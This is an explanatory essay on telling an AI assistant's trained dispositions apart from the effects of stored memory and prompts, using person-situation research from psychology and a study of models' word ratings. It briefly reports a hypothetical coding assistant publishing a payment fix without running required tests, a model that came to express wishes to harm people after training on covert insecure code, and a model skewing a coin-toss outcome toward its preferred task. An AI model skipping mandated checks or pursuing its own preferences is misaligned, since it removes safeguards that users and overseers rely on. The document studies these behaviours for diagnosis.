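# Separating trained dispositions from the effects of memory and prompting in AI assistants

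## The question and the psychology behind it

An AI assistant is a product that answers questions and does tasks using a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. When an assistant behaves in an unwanted way, the cause may be how its developer trained the model, material saved from earlier sessions, or the wording of the current request. The remedy has to match the cause, or the behaviour will continue. A developer can retrain the model, a user can delete a stored note, and anyone can rephrase a request.

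Suppose a small company uses a coding assistant to maintain its payment software and requires automated tests to run before any change goes live. An employee asks for a fix, and the assistant writes and publishes it without running the tests. The model may tend to skip checks whenever a task looks small, whoever is asking. It may have read a three-week-old note to skip the tests because they were broken, written when the test server was down. Or the employee may have written that customers were waiting and the fix had to be quick. The published change looks the same in each case, and more than one of these explanations may be true.

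The first explanation concerns a disposition, a tendency to behave a certain way in certain situations. Training fixes this tendency in a model by adjusting its weights, the many numbers that determine how the model turns input into output. The old note belongs to the accumulated context, which is everything the model reads from earlier turns and sessions before it answers, including stored memory. The employee's message is part of the prompt, the instructions for the present task from either the user or the operator who set up the assistant.

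### How an assistant remembers

*Memory* is a misleading word for what current assistants have. *AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey of memory in brains and in AI agents, distinguishes the weights, which freeze when training ends, from the context window, which is the text a model can take in at one time, and from external stores that a program can search. Most assistants remember by means of such a store. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) writes the arrangement as a formula, which in slightly simplified form is

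y ~ f_θ( x ⊕ ψ(M; q) )

Here y is the answer, θ the weights, x the present input and M the memory store. The function ψ searches the store with a query q, and ⊕ joins what it finds to the input, often by pasting in the text. The sign ~ means the program samples the answer from a range of probable ones, so the same input can produce different answers on different runs. Storing a new memory changes M but not θ.

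Each session of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, starts with a fresh context window. According to Anthropic's documentation, two things carry knowledge between sessions: instruction files that people write, and notes that Claude writes for itself from the user's corrections and preferences. At the start of every conversation, the program loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the notes' index, whichever comes first. Longer notes sit in separate files, which the model opens only when it needs them, so a stored note may not affect a given session because it never enters the context window. The model treats all this text as context and may not follow it, and if two instructions conflict, it may follow either. A company that wants its tests to run every time has to set up a hook, a script that runs whatever the model does.

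ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of saved entries, which the system wrote during a conversation, mostly in response to strong cues such as "remember". OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the successor, a background process that goes through past chats and keeps rewriting a profile of the user without waiting for a request. OpenAI released a first version in April 2025 and a much more capable one in 2026. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the material can also include custom instructions, files and connected email, and the sources displayed under an answer may not include every factor that shaped it. A user who wonders why ChatGPT said something therefore cannot inspect the whole of M. The closest they can get to a clean comparison is a temporary chat with personalisation switched off, but this removes memories and custom instructions together, so if the behaviour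 disappears, the user still does not know which of them was responsible.

Claude's chat application saves separate topics to memory during a conversation and can search old chats when asked, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Deleting a conversation does not delete the memory entries that came from it, so an entry can remain after the record of its origin is gone. Users can also pause memory, which keeps the entries but stops Claude from using them. Pausing is more useful than deleting for finding the cause of a behavior, because the same memory can be tested both off and on again.

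The weights do not always stay fixed. *Route to Remember* (2026) trained a user's memories into a model's weights. The resulting model did well on recent material, but its recall of facts worsened as they aged, and it failed to detect when a fact had never been recorded. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) explains that most deployed agents keep memory outside the weights because a fact stored in the weights is hard to find, delete, or update without more training. Context can also affect the weights more slowly. OpenAI may use the chats and remembered information of personal accounts to improve its models if the user leaves the relevant setting on, so this year's accumulated context can shape a later model's dispositions. A provider may also replace the model behind a product between two sessions, which changes θ without any action by the user.

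### Memory that the assistant wrote

Most of an assistant's memory is written by the system itself, which makes it harder to separate from disposition than a human-written instruction file. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined the data of 80 ChatGPT users who had obtained a copy under European law and donated it for research. The files held 2,050 memory entries, from 65 of the 80 people. For each entry, the researchers searched the user's preceding message for words such as "remember", "save" or "forget". Only 84 messages, about 4%, contained such a request. The system had created the other 96% of entries unprompted.

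A keyword search misses requests phrased in unusual words, so the exact percentage is somewhat uncertain. But Zaman and Hoque (2026) reported nearly the same result in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*. They studied 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, using a list of trigger phrases that covered several languages and allowed for misspellings, and found that over 95% of the memory entries followed no explicit request. Both studies looked at the older list of saved entries, not the newer background process, which needs no request.

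Unprompted entries can be accurate. Dash and colleagues judged 84% of them to be directly grounded in what the user had written. But the system still selected the information and worded the entries. About 52% of the entries contained psychological information, such as a note that a user fears failure when making career decisions. Zaman and Hoque found that the memory tended to record passing symptoms as lasting diagnoses. Another model reading the same conversations might have kept different information, or added qualifiers such as "last week" or "possibly".

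The formula's terms θ and M are distinct when the assistant answers, but the separation is not clean, because an earlier run of the same θ wrote much of M. Suppose the payment company's assistant itself responded to one afternoon's server failure by writing a standing note to skip the tests. Deleting the note stops the behaviour, which suggests that the memory caused it. But the tendency to turn a temporary problem into a permanent rule is still in the weights, and the next outage may well lead to another note. What sustains the behaviour now can differ from what first produced it, and an investigator has to decide which of the two to look for.

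### Newcomb's boys and Mischel's challenge

Psychologists have long argued about a human version of this problem, known as the person-situation debate. Early personality research assumed that people's traits show up in every situation. A boy who talks more than his friends at breakfast, for example, should also talk more than they do on a hike. Cross-situational consistency is the degree to which such differences between people carry over from one situation to another. Researchers measure it with a correlation, which is 1 if everyone's relative standing carries over perfectly and 0 if standing in one situation doesn't help predict standing in the other.

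In 1929 Theodore Newcomb published a study of 51 boys at a summer camp. Observers kept daily records of behaviour related to extraversion in 21 situations, such as how much of the time a boy talked at the table or played alone. Mischel (2004) recounts in *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* that the average correlation across situations was about .14. The result shocked Newcomb, who eventually switched to social psychology.

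Walter Mischel turned many such results into a general challenge with his 1968 book *Personality and Assessment*. Correlations between trait measures and behaviour, or between behaviour in one situation and in another, rarely rose much above .30. At .30, one measure accounts for only 9% (.30 squared) of the variance in the other. Mischel concluded that broad traits, with the possible exception of intelligence, were untenable. Many colleagues read the book as an attempt to discredit their field. Mischel later said that researchers had been looking for consistency in the wrong places.

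One answer was that a correlation of .30 is stronger than it sounds. In 1983 David Funder and Daniel Ozer took famous demonstrations of the power of situations, including Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, and converted their results to the same scale. They found correlations of around .40 at most, so situations did not obviously explain more than traits did.

Seymour Epstein's reply of 1979 went further. A single occasion is a poor measure of anybody, Epstein argued, because a headache or a quarrel can swamp a person's usual manner. Averages over many occasions are far steadier. The Spearman-Brown formula, an old tool of test construction, gives the size of the effect. If single occasions correlate r with one another, then two separate averages of k occasions each should correlate

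r_k = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

With r = .20 and k = 20, this is 4 / 4.8, or .83. We can treat each observation as the person's typical level plus a deviation unrelated to the next one. A correlation of .20 then means that typical levels contribute one part of the variance (the statistical measure of spread) and deviations contribute four. Averaging twenty occasions leaves the one part unchanged and divides the four by twenty, which makes 0.2. Typical levels now account for 1 out of 1.2 parts, or .83.

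By the same formula, Newcomb's average correlation of .14 over 21 situations implies that the boys' overall averages should correlate about .77 with their averages over another 21 similar situations. The boys did differ dependably, but knowing this would have been little help in predicting whether a particular boy would talk at lunch.

If an AI assistant skips a test once, that is weak evidence that the model is careless. But a score averaged over thousands of test questions can be extremely stable and still be nearly useless for predicting what the model will do on one occasion, with a particular memory and request.

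Mischel accepted the arithmetic but objected that the formula treats every departure from a person's average as noise, even though some departures recur. He gave the example of two people with the same overall level of aggression. One is aggressive towards people he has power over and exceptionally friendly to people who have power over him, while the other shows the opposite pattern. Averaging makes the two look identical. In a study of college students that Mischel published with Philip Peake in 1982, conscientious behaviour varied a great deal from one kind of situation to another, but students behaved much the same way when a closely similar situation recurred. Such if-then signatures, stable patterns of which situations raise a behaviour and which lower it, were the subject of a later summer-camp study.

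The same objection applies to AI assistants. Two models might each skip a safety check in one session out of ten, one only when the user is in a hurry and the other only when a memory note casts doubt on the tests. A leaderboard based on averages would rank them equal, but the company would need to fix each one differently.

Mischel complains that both camps spent years treating the matter as zero-sum, so that the more the person explained behaviour, the less the situation could. Researchers can calculate variance shares, the portion of all differences in behaviour associated with each factor. But factors can also interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on another. For example, a memory note might make one model careless but leave a second model unaffected. Treating the model and the memory as competing explanations leaves out this interaction.

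### Strong and weak situations

Some situations leave little room for character. Nearly everyone stops at a red traffic light, but at a yellow light bold drivers speed up and cautious ones brake. Psychologists call the red light a strong situation and the yellow light a weak one. According to Mischel (1973), a situation is strong to the degree that everyone understands it the same way, expects the same response to be right, has reason to give that response and is able to give it.

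The idea is popular, but the evidence for it is somewhat uneven. Meyer, Dalal and Bonaccio found in 2009 that conscientiousness predicts job performance better in occupations that leave people more latitude, as the theory implies. In a 2017 test, Maaß and Ziegler did not find that situational cues govern how much narcissists promote themselves. Other critics have complained that people accept the principle without testing it.

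Even so, it is a useful warning to anyone who designs a test for an AI assistant. An operator's instruction that the system will reject any change without a test report is a red light. If ten models all run the tests under that instruction, the result reveals very little about their dispositions. A request to "be careful with the payments code" is closer to a yellow light, and differences between models can appear. Memory can also act as a red light. A stored note that flatly forbids running the tests would lead many obedient models to skip them. It would be odd to call all of them careless, because they are showing a readiness to follow stored instructions. That may not be a fault, and if it is, it needs a different remedy from carelessness.

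### Kelley's covariation test

In 1967, Harold Kelley proposed a way of reasoning from behaviour to cause that resembles an informal experiment. Suppose a basketball player misses a free throw. To find the cause, we would check whether other players also miss at that basket (consensus), whether this player misses only there (distinctiveness), and whether the player misses there again on another night (consistency). If other players score there and this one misses at every basket, night after night, the cause is probably the player. If everybody misses there and this player scores elsewhere, the cause is more likely something about the setting, such as the lighting.

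Translated to an assistant, Kelley's questions are whether other models do it when they have the same memory and prompt, whether this model does it only with this memory or only with this prompt, and whether it recurs on a rerun. Distinctiveness has to be split in two, because the memory and the prompt can vary separately. Provided that the skipped check does recur, the main patterns are these:

| Other models, same memory and prompt | This model, memory removed | This model, prompt reworded | Likely cause |
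|---|---|---|---|
| run the check | still skips | still skips | a disposition of this model |
| skip it | runs the check | still skips | accumulated context |
| skip it | still skips | runs the check | the prompt |
| run the check | runs the check | still skips | an interaction between this model and this memory |
| skip it | still skips | still skips | a disposition the models share, or something in the task |

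Investigators of AI have a great advantage over Kelley's observers. A tester who controls the model and its files can rerun almost exactly the same situation with one memory removed, and can repeat this a hundred times, which nobody could do with the basketball player.

The hundred runs are necessary because the answers vary. If the assistant skips the check in three runs out of ten with the note and in one out of ten without it, the difference could easily be luck. Each entry in the table is a frequency, and "still skips" should mean that the frequency hardly changed over many runs.

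Consensus is also harder to interpret for models than for people. Developers train their models on overlapping collections of text and with similar methods, so several models may share a bad habit. Their agreement would then look like an effect of the situation, which is why the last row of the table remains ambiguous. The test can also establish that the behaviour follows the note in memory, but only the note's history can show whether it records a user's order or the model's own hasty generalisation.

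### What training might fix

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), written at Anthropic, offers one account of what a disposition in a language model is. In the first phase of training, a model learns to predict text from books, websites and other documents. To predict what people in those documents will say next, it has to model their beliefs, aims and manners, so it learns to simulate many characters. Later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant that users meet. A persona is the character a model presents, and on this account the Assistant persona's traits explain most of what an AI assistant does.

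It is, in effect, a trait theory. It predicts that training a model on one narrow behaviour should change others, because the model learns what sort of character would behave like that. Marks and colleagues point to experiments in which developers trained a model to slip insecure code into answers to ordinary programming requests. The model went on to express a wish to harm people in conversations that had nothing to do with code. This wider change did not appear when the training requests asked openly for insecure code, which fits the theory, since writing insecure code on request does not imply a malicious character.

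In this account, training sets a default persona, but context still matters a great deal because a prompt or a conversation can move the model towards another. Marks and colleagues cite work that located patterns of internal activity corresponding to traits such as sycophancy, which is agreeing with or praising a user more than the facts warrant. Training data can strengthen these patterns, and so can an operator's instructions or a few examples in the conversation. If training and context act through the same internal patterns, then finding the sycophancy pattern active while a model flatters someone does not establish which of them activated it. An investigator would still have to change the memory and the prompt and check whether the flattery changes.

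Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and one of their experiments shows why. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a user's message in which a coin toss decides between a task the model prefers and one it strongly disprefers, and let the model continue the message. It wrote the outcome leading to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time. Over many variants of the experiment, the model as it was before the later training usually split about evenly. The Assistant's preferences had affected what the model wrote even in the user's voice, so a disposition in the weights may extend beyond the persona. The account also gives no way to calculate how far a particular memory note, or a month of conversation, will move a given model from its default.

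## The summer-camp study that measured if-then patterns

Psychologists had a similar problem with people. Any small set of observations looks uneven by chance, so Mischel needed a way to show that if-then signatures were real. Yuichi Shoda, Mischel and Jack Wright published a method in 1994 and applied it to children at a summer camp.

### The camp and its five situations

The camp was a residential treatment programme for children aged 7 to 13 with behaviour problems, particularly aggression and poor self-control. Observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours over six weeks (Mischel and Shoda, 1995, *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*).

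Newcomb had divided camp life into places and activities, such as the dining table. Mischel and Shoda thought these were poor units, because knowing how a boy behaves at woodwork helps to predict his behaviour only at woodwork. Other children may tease him at woodwork, at lunch or on a hike, and he might react the same way each time. Mischel and Shoda therefore wanted to define situations by psychological features, such as teasing, that recur in many places.

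To find those features, they asked children and staff to say everything they could about a particular child. They recorded the answers and picked out the qualifications people added, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". A cluster analysis, which sorts similar items into groups, identified two main features: whether the encounter was pleasant or unpleasant, and whether it involved another child or an adult counsellor.

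The researchers then chose five common encounters that an observer could recognise on sight:

- a peer teased, provoked or threatened the child
- an adult warned the child
- an adult gave the child a time-out, which meant exclusion from the group's activity for a while
- a peer made a friendly approach
- an adult praised the child

For each encounter, observers noted how the child responded. The analysis covered verbal aggression, physical aggression, compliance, whining and prosocial talk (friendly or considerate remarks).

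### From counts to a profile

The calculation starts with how often a child shows a behaviour in a given situation. If peers tease a girl forty times and she answers with insults on twenty of those occasions, her rate is .50. The next step is to standardise the rate by comparing it with the other children's rates in the same situation:

z = (p − m) / d

Here p is the child's rate, m is the average rate of all the children in that situation, and d is the standard deviation, which measures how much the children's rates vary. A score of 0 means the child is average for that situation, and a score of 1 means the child is one standard deviation above average.

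Without this step, nearly every child would seem to have a stable pattern, because most children get angrier when teased than when praised, and will do so again next week. Since most children share this pattern, it doesn't distinguish one child from another.

A child's five standardised scores form a profile, which can be drawn as a line that rises and falls across the five situations. The researchers drew two profiles for each child from non-overlapping sets of encounters and correlated them. Unlike Newcomb's correlations, this one is calculated separately for each child, and it shows whether the two profiles have their high and low points in the same situations.

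It helps to write each rate as a sum:

rate = child's general level + situation's general effect + child's own reaction to that situation + chance

Standardising removes the situation's general effect. The correlation doesn't depend on a profile's overall height, so it removes the child's general level. This leaves only chance and the interaction between child and situation, which is the child's own reaction to that situation. The study tested the prediction that if people had only general levels of aggression, everything left over would be chance and the correlations would average zero.

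### Two assistants with the same average

The same arithmetic works for AI assistants. Suppose two coding assistants, P and Q, each handle many requests of four kinds, and a tester records how often each skips the automated tests.

| How often the assistant skips the tests | Routine request | User in a hurry | Large change | Small change | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, first month | 10% | 70% | 20% | 60% | 40% |
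| P, later month | 20% | 60% | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| Q, first month | 70% | 10% | 60% | 20% | 40% |

Suppose also that a larger group of assistants averages 40% in every situation, with the same spread in each. Standardising would then shift and rescale all the numbers in the same way without changing any correlation, so we can work with the percentages.

P's first profile departs from its average by −30, +30, −20 and +20, and the later one by −20, +20, −10 and +10. Multiplying the pairs and adding the products gives 600 + 600 + 200 + 200, or 1,600. The squares of the first set add up to 2,600 and those of the second to 1,000. The correlation is 1,600 / √(2,600 × 1,000), or .99, so P's signature has hardly changed.

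Q departs from the average by +30, −30, +20 and −20, the reverse of P, so the correlation between them is −1. P gets careless when the user is in a hurry, while Q gets careless when nothing seems urgent. Q skips more tests than P in two situations and fewer in the other two, so neither is consistently more careless. Mischel and Shoda point out that such reversals must occur to some extent wherever individuals have stable and distinctive profiles. Each time two profiles cross, who ranks higher changes, which limits how much cross-situational consistency there can be.

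A profile correlation can also stay high after a large change. If P became 30 points worse in every situation, its rates would be 40, 100, 50 and 90%. The correlation with its first profile would be 1, although P would now skip the tests 70% of the time on average. A tester therefore has to report the average alongside the correlation. Mischel calls these the elevation and the shape of a signature and considers both to be forms of consistency.

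### What the researchers found

As in Newcomb's camp, children who were unusually aggressive in one type of situation were often not unusually aggressive in another, but their profiles across situations repeated. The researchers published two children's profiles as illustrations. Child 9 was more than two standard deviations above average in verbal aggression when an adult gave a warning, and below average when a peer made a friendly approach. This child's two profiles correlated .89. Child 28 was most aggressive when a peer made a friendly approach and not especially aggressive after a warning, with a correlation of .49. The two children had similar overall levels of verbal aggression, according to a Macmillan textbook caption, *Situation-specific profiles of verbal aggression for two children*.

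The researchers also averaged the correlations over all the children, and then repeated the analysis with only the three unpleasant situations:

| Behaviour | All five situations | Three unpleasant situations |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal aggression | .47 | .48 |
| Compliance | .41 | .45 |
| Whining | .28 | .08 (not significant) |
| Prosocial talk | .19 | .20 (not significant) |
| Physical aggression | not computed | .32 |

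Physical aggression has no figure for all five situations because only one child all summer responded to an adult's praise with it. The children therefore differed too little in that situation for their scores to be standardised.

Every average in the five-situation column was significantly above zero, so the prediction that only chance would remain was wrong. By the calculation above, the .47 for verbal aggression means very roughly that half of what remained in a profile was the child's own recurring reaction and half was chance. For prosocial talk, the recurring part was only about a fifth. Each profile used only some of a child's encounters. The Spearman-Brown formula suggests that profiles based on twice as many would correlate about .64 for verbal aggression and .32 for prosocial talk.

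When the analysis was limited to the three unpleasant situations (teasing by a peer, a warning and a time-out), the children's profiles still showed stability for verbal aggression and compliance. Many children must therefore have reacted differently to these three situations, in ways that recurred. This counts against the possible objection that the profiles only separated children who react badly to harsh treatment from those who react oddly to kindness, because the stability should then have vanished once the pleasant situations were removed. The results for whining do not support the same conclusion.

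Shoda, Mischel and Wright also found that children's behavior was more consistent between situations that were more alike psychologically. A warning and a time-out are both unpleasant and both involve an adult, so a child's relative standing carries over better between them than between teasing by a peer and praise from an adult, which differ in both respects. This helps explain the low correlations in earlier research. Newcomb's average combined situations that were psychologically similar with others that had only the camp in common.

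### A theory of stable variation

Mischel and Shoda built their cognitive-affective system theory on these results. They describe personality as a network of five kinds of mental units: ways of interpreting events, expectations and beliefs, feelings, goals and values, and skills and plans. People differ in how easily each unit becomes active and in how the units are connected to excite or inhibit one another. The connections are relatively stable, but each situation activates a different part of the network, so behaviour can change from hour to hour while the personality stays the same.

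One of their examples is a patient waiting for medical test results. The patient notices signs of danger, interprets them as a threat to health, and becomes anxious. The anxiety makes the patient look for more signs, and believing that nothing can be done makes the anxiety worse. Another patient in the same waiting room might notice the same signs but not connect them with helplessness, and so would behave differently.

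The network can also produce opposite signatures. Suppose a woman gets irritated when people ignore her, while a man who prefers to be left alone gets irritated when people tell him personal stories. Only the woman will be irritable in an office where people rarely chat, and only the man will be in a talkative one. Their average irritability could still be the same.

To check that such a system would behave as they expected, Mischel and Shoda simulated 100 people who differed only in their network connections, and put each through 15 situations. The stability of the simulated profiles averaged .66, and 90 of the 100 scored above .20. The simulated people also differed in their average levels of behaviour, although the program contained no unit for a general trait.

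Mischel and Shoda acknowledge that the .66 depends on how much randomness they put into the simulation, so it is not evidence about real people. The simulation is more useful for showing that average differences can arise without any component that corresponds to them. In *Construing Persons in Context*, Cervone, Shoda and Downey (2007) likewise argue that we can call someone conscientious even if that person's mind has no structure "of conscientiousness". Similarly, an assistant that often skips tests need not have a single carelessness mechanism in its weights. But Marks and colleagues note that language models do have internal patterns that correspond to traits, so this part of the theory may fit people better than it fits models.

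The camp data support the existence of stable profiles much more strongly than they support this explanation of them, because a child who had simply learned a separate habit for each kind of encounter would also show stable profiles. Mischel later described the theory as a meta-theory, a framework meant to prompt more specific questions. Cervone and colleagues borrow the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's example of the ancient Babylonians, who could predict eclipses from tables of past ones without understanding why eclipses happen. Like those tables, an if-then profile can be very useful, in this case for deciding when to supervise an assistant, but it does not explain why the assistant behaves that way.

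### Few situations and few occasions

Five situations are very few for a correlation. If a child's scores were all random noise, two five-point profiles would still correlate .49 or higher about one time in five, so Child 28's figure is weak evidence about Child 28. A correlation as high as Child 9's .89 would occur by luck about one time in fifty. That is stronger evidence, but the researchers chose Child 9 as an example. With four situations, as in the example of P and Q, random profiles are equally likely to produce any correlation between −1 and 1. With three, half of all random correlations are above .7 or below −.7.

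The researchers based their conclusion on averages over many children, which largely cancel out such accidents. Someone diagnosing one assistant can't average over many subjects, so they need more situations than the camp study used.

Each point on a profile must also be based on enough occasions. If an assistant really skips the tests 60% of the time, a measurement from ten runs will typically be off by about 15 percentage points, and one from a hundred runs by about 5. *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency* (Diener and Larsen, 1984) found the same problem in people's feelings. Its 42 participants reported their feelings on 3,512 randomly chosen occasions. Single responses were seldom highly consistent, while averages tended to be both stable and consistent. The camp researchers had 167 hours of observation per child, but some encounters were rarer than others, so a child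 whom adults seldom praised would have an unreliable score for praise.

### Who decides what counts as a situation

The camp researchers took their situations from the children's and staff's own descriptions. Mischel and Shoda warn that if a researcher picks features that mean nothing to the participants, the participants' behaviour will not vary meaningfully across those features, and their profiles will look unstable even if they have strong signatures. A low profile correlation can therefore mean either that there is no pattern or that the researcher divided up the situations badly.

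There is no standard list of situations. Saucier, Bel-Bahar and Fernandez (2007) wrote that the lack of a representative set had limited the development of this approach. Psychologists have since proposed several lists of the ways people perceive situations, for example as dutiful, threatening or sociable. But Bauditz, Gander and colleagues (2026), in *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations*, know of no broadly accepted general taxonomy of situations' objective features, such as who is present and what they are doing.

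Bauditz and colleagues separate contact, which is what a person encounters, from construal, which is how the person interprets it. Studies of everyday life tend to mix the two up. Two drivers in the same traffic jam have the same contact, but one may feel trapped while the other enjoys the music.

The if-then profiles in the camp study are real regularities, but we cannot be sure that they come entirely from the child. Observers recorded that a peer had teased a child, but some children may have been teased more cruelly than others. If the same bully teased the same boy all summer, the boy's profile would show a stable peak for teasing, partly because of the bully. Children also provoke some of the treatment they get.

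To reduce the problem, Bauditz and colleagues studied 189 people in six weekly online group conversations that followed a standard procedure, so that everyone had similar contact. They compared the results with reports from 1,596 people in daily life. In both studies, people's momentary behaviour was related to how they perceived the situation, with small to medium effects. In daily life, some of these relations changed in size or reversed depending on the company, place or activity. Bauditz and colleagues conclude that construal is a primary driver of the relations, but accept that their design does not fully separate it from contact.

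With AI assistants, a tester can hold contact constant, but construal remains a problem. A tester may label two requests "user in a hurry" when the model responds mainly to their length. Asking several people to sort the requests would not solve this, since they could all agree and still miss the feature that most affects the model's response.

### Replication and size of effect

Mischel and Shoda found a similar pattern when they reanalysed the 1982 study of student conscientiousness, in which 63 students had said how consistent they thought they were. Those who considered themselves consistent were no more consistent across situations than those who didn't. But their if-then profiles had an average stability of nearly .5, while the other students' profiles had almost no stability. People's sense of their own consistency may therefore come from recognising their own if-then pattern. This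 is encouraging because the students were older than the campers and were not in treatment, but the same research group did the reanalysis.

A much larger test, *Behavioral Consistency in the Digital Age* (2022), repeated a classic study of consistency within individuals using 28,692 days of smartphone data from 780 people. Daily profiles of app use were far more alike within one person than between different people. A program trained on six days of data about how often each person opened each app could pick the right person out of the 780 in 35.8% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. However, people choose their apps, whereas the campers did not choose to be teased, so some of this consistency is in what people seek out. This makes it weaker evidence about how they respond to a given situation.

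The closest large test is *Individual differences in contingencies between situation characteristics*, which combined five studies with 952 participants and 32,052 assessments in everyday life. It measured how strongly each person's behaviour changed with features of the situation, for example how much more outgoing someone became in more sociable company. These individual differences had an average reliability of .47 and an average stability of .43 over a short period. The stability figure is a latent estimate, which allows for measurement error, so it suggests more real change than the camp's uncorrected .47 for verbal aggression. The two figures were calculated differently, so the comparison is only rough.

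If-then patterns in people seem to be real but moderate, and they vary a good deal between behaviours. It is less clear how long they last, because the camp profiles all came from one six-week summer, and a child's pattern might look quite different a year later.

### Fleeson's distributions

William Fleeson described the same variability as a distribution of behaviour. Participants in studies of this kind carry a handheld computer for a few weeks and rate their current behaviour several times a day, on scales from 1 to 7 for five broad traits such as extraversion. Each person's ratings show how often they act at each level of a trait. Fleeson (2004), in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate*, proposes thinking of someone's personality as this whole distribution instead of a single level.

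A typical person's behaviour varied more from one occasion to another than people's averages differed from one another, and it varied as much as emotions do. But people's averages were stable, correlating about .9 between one week and another.

These findings are compatible. Bauditz and colleagues cite estimates that differences between people make up only 18 to 33% of the variance in momentary behaviour. Five ratings a day give 35 a week. With single-occasion correlations of .18 to .33, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts that weekly averages will correlate between .88 and .95. So Fleeson concludes that both sides of the person-situation debate were right: traits predict a person's average behaviour very well but their behaviour at a given moment poorly.

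A distribution shows how often each level of behaviour occurs, but not in which situations. In the first month, P and Q had the same four rates, 10, 20, 60 and 70%, in a different order. Their distributions, in Fleeson's sense, are therefore identical, even though one is careless under pressure and the other when there is none.

*Whole trait theory* (Fleeson and Jayawickreme, 2015) addresses this by dividing a trait into a distribution that describes how a person behaves and a set of social-cognitive mechanisms that explains why. These mechanisms are broadly the kind of mental processes in Mischel and Shoda's network. On this view, the two accounts largely agree. Both accept that people have stable average levels, that variation around those levels is more than measurement error, and that the same sort of processes explain it. They still differ over what is basic. Fleeson wants psychologists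 to use traits "without apology", while Cervone and colleagues regard the average as only a statistic that an investigator computes.

For an assistant, it makes sense to measure both average behaviour and reactions to particular situations, because neither can be inferred from the other. In the five everyday-life studies, people's reactions to situations were only weakly and inconsistently related to their average behaviour. An average also depends on how often each situation comes up. If four-fifths of a company's requests come from users in a hurry and the rest are routine, P will skip the tests 58% of the time and Q only 22%, although both averaged 40% when the four situations were equally common.

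## Ten language models rated on the same hundred thousand words

Unlike the camp researchers, who could not give every child the same provocation, a tester can give every model the same text. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) did this to ask whether models differ in how they respond to particular things, or whether the differences people notice come from general answering habits and chance.

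The researchers chose ten open-weight models (anyone can download their weights) from developers including Alibaba, Google, IBM and OpenAI. Each model rated 107,083 words on 14 scales that psychologists had already used with people. Some scales ask how exciting, funny or concrete a word is. Others ask how strongly its meaning involves taste or smell, how masculine or feminine it is, or at what age people learn it. Each model rated each word five times per scale, with the usual randomness in its answers, so each word received 50 ratings per scale. The total was about 74.9 million ratings after the researchers removed a small number of invalid answers.

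Kriegmair and Wulff collected each rating in a separate conversation, using a single message to explain the scale, present one word and ask for one number. They preferred this to personality questionnaires, which psychologists wrote for people to describe themselves and may not measure the same thing in a model.

### The four parts of a rating

The analysis splits each rating into a sum:

y_ijk = μ + τ_i + β_j + ι_ij + ε_ijk

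Here y_ijk is the rating of word i by model j on repeat k, and μ is the average of all ratings on that scale. The other terms are:

- τ_i, the shared judgement: how far the models as a group place this word above or below the average
- β_j, the model's bias: how far this model's ratings lie above or below the average, over all words
- ι_ij, the interaction: how far this model's typical rating of this word departs from what τ and β together predict
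- ε_ijk, the residual: how far one repeat departs from the model's typical rating of the word

This is the same calculation as in the camp study, with words in place of situations and models in place of children. Kriegmair and Wulff call τ "trait", which is a little confusing because τ describes the word rather than any model.

An invented example with two models and three words shows how the terms work. The numbers are ratings from 1 (calm) to 9 (excited), averaged over repeats so that we can ignore the residual.

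| | thunder | exam | pillow | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Model B | 8 | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| Both | 8 | 7 | 3 | 6 |

The overall average is 6. Thunder's average rating is 2 higher, so its τ is +2. A's ratings average 1 below the overall average and B's average 1 above, so their β terms are −1 and +1. We would therefore expect A to rate thunder 6 + 2 − 1 = 7 and B to rate it 6 + 2 + 1 = 9. Both rated it 8, which is 1 higher than expected for A and 1 lower than expected for B, so their interactions are +1 and −1.

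To get variance shares, we square the effects and average them. The words contribute 4.67, the models 1 and the interactions 0.67. These add up to 6.33, the variance of the six ratings, so the shares are 73.7%, 15.8% and 10.5%.

A crossed random-effects model does much the same for all the words at once. "Crossed" means every language model rates every word. "Random effects" means the analysis treats the words and language models as samples from larger populations and estimates how much each kind of effect varies, allowing for noise.

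The separation works only because every model rated every word more than once. If A had rated only "thunder" and B only "pillow", the gap between their ratings could come from the words or from the models. If only A had been studied, an unusual rating of "thunder" would look the same as one that all the models share. And if each model had rated each word only once, a consistent difference in how one model rates a word would look the same as chance variation. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) has this last limitation. Several models scored the same texts, and differences between the texts accounted for 34.4% of the variance on average, but the residual mixes each model's particular response to a text with noise.

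### What the ratings showed

Averaged over the 14 scales, the shared judgement accounted for 32.1% of the variance and the interaction for 16.9%. The other 51% was bias and noise. The interaction was smallest, at 4.8%, for how positive or negative a word is, and largest, at 34.0%, for how masculine or feminine it is. So the models' ratings largely agree on which words are pleasant, but differ more from model to model on which are masculine.

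The models' ratings correlated only moderately with published human ratings, between .48 and .67. Some of the models' agreement with each other may well come from overlapping training data, which also makes consensus hard to interpret in Kelley's test.

An analysis can show a small interaction even in data that contain none. Kriegmair and Wulff estimated the size of this error by simulating each scale 100 times without the interaction and analysing the simulated ratings in the same way. The false interaction stayed below 0.033% of the variance, so chance cannot explain shares of 4.8% or more.

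It is harder to rule out that the models just use the rating scale differently. In the invented example, A uses nearly the whole scale and B stays in the upper half, and A's ratings are more extreme at both ends. Because β can only move all of a model's ratings up or down together, this difference ends up in the interaction, but we would not call it a distinctive view of thunder.

In another test, they used each model's deviations (the estimated ι terms) on 13 scales to predict its deviations on the fourteenth, then tried the same prediction with the other models' deviations. For all ten models, the model's own deviations predicted better, by a factor of between 1.74 and 3.43. If the deviations came only from wide or narrow use of the scale, they would all follow the shared judgement of the words, and other models' deviations should predict about as well. The factor does not measure how accurate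 the predictions were, though, since explaining 3% of the variance against 1% gives the same ratio as 60% against 20%.

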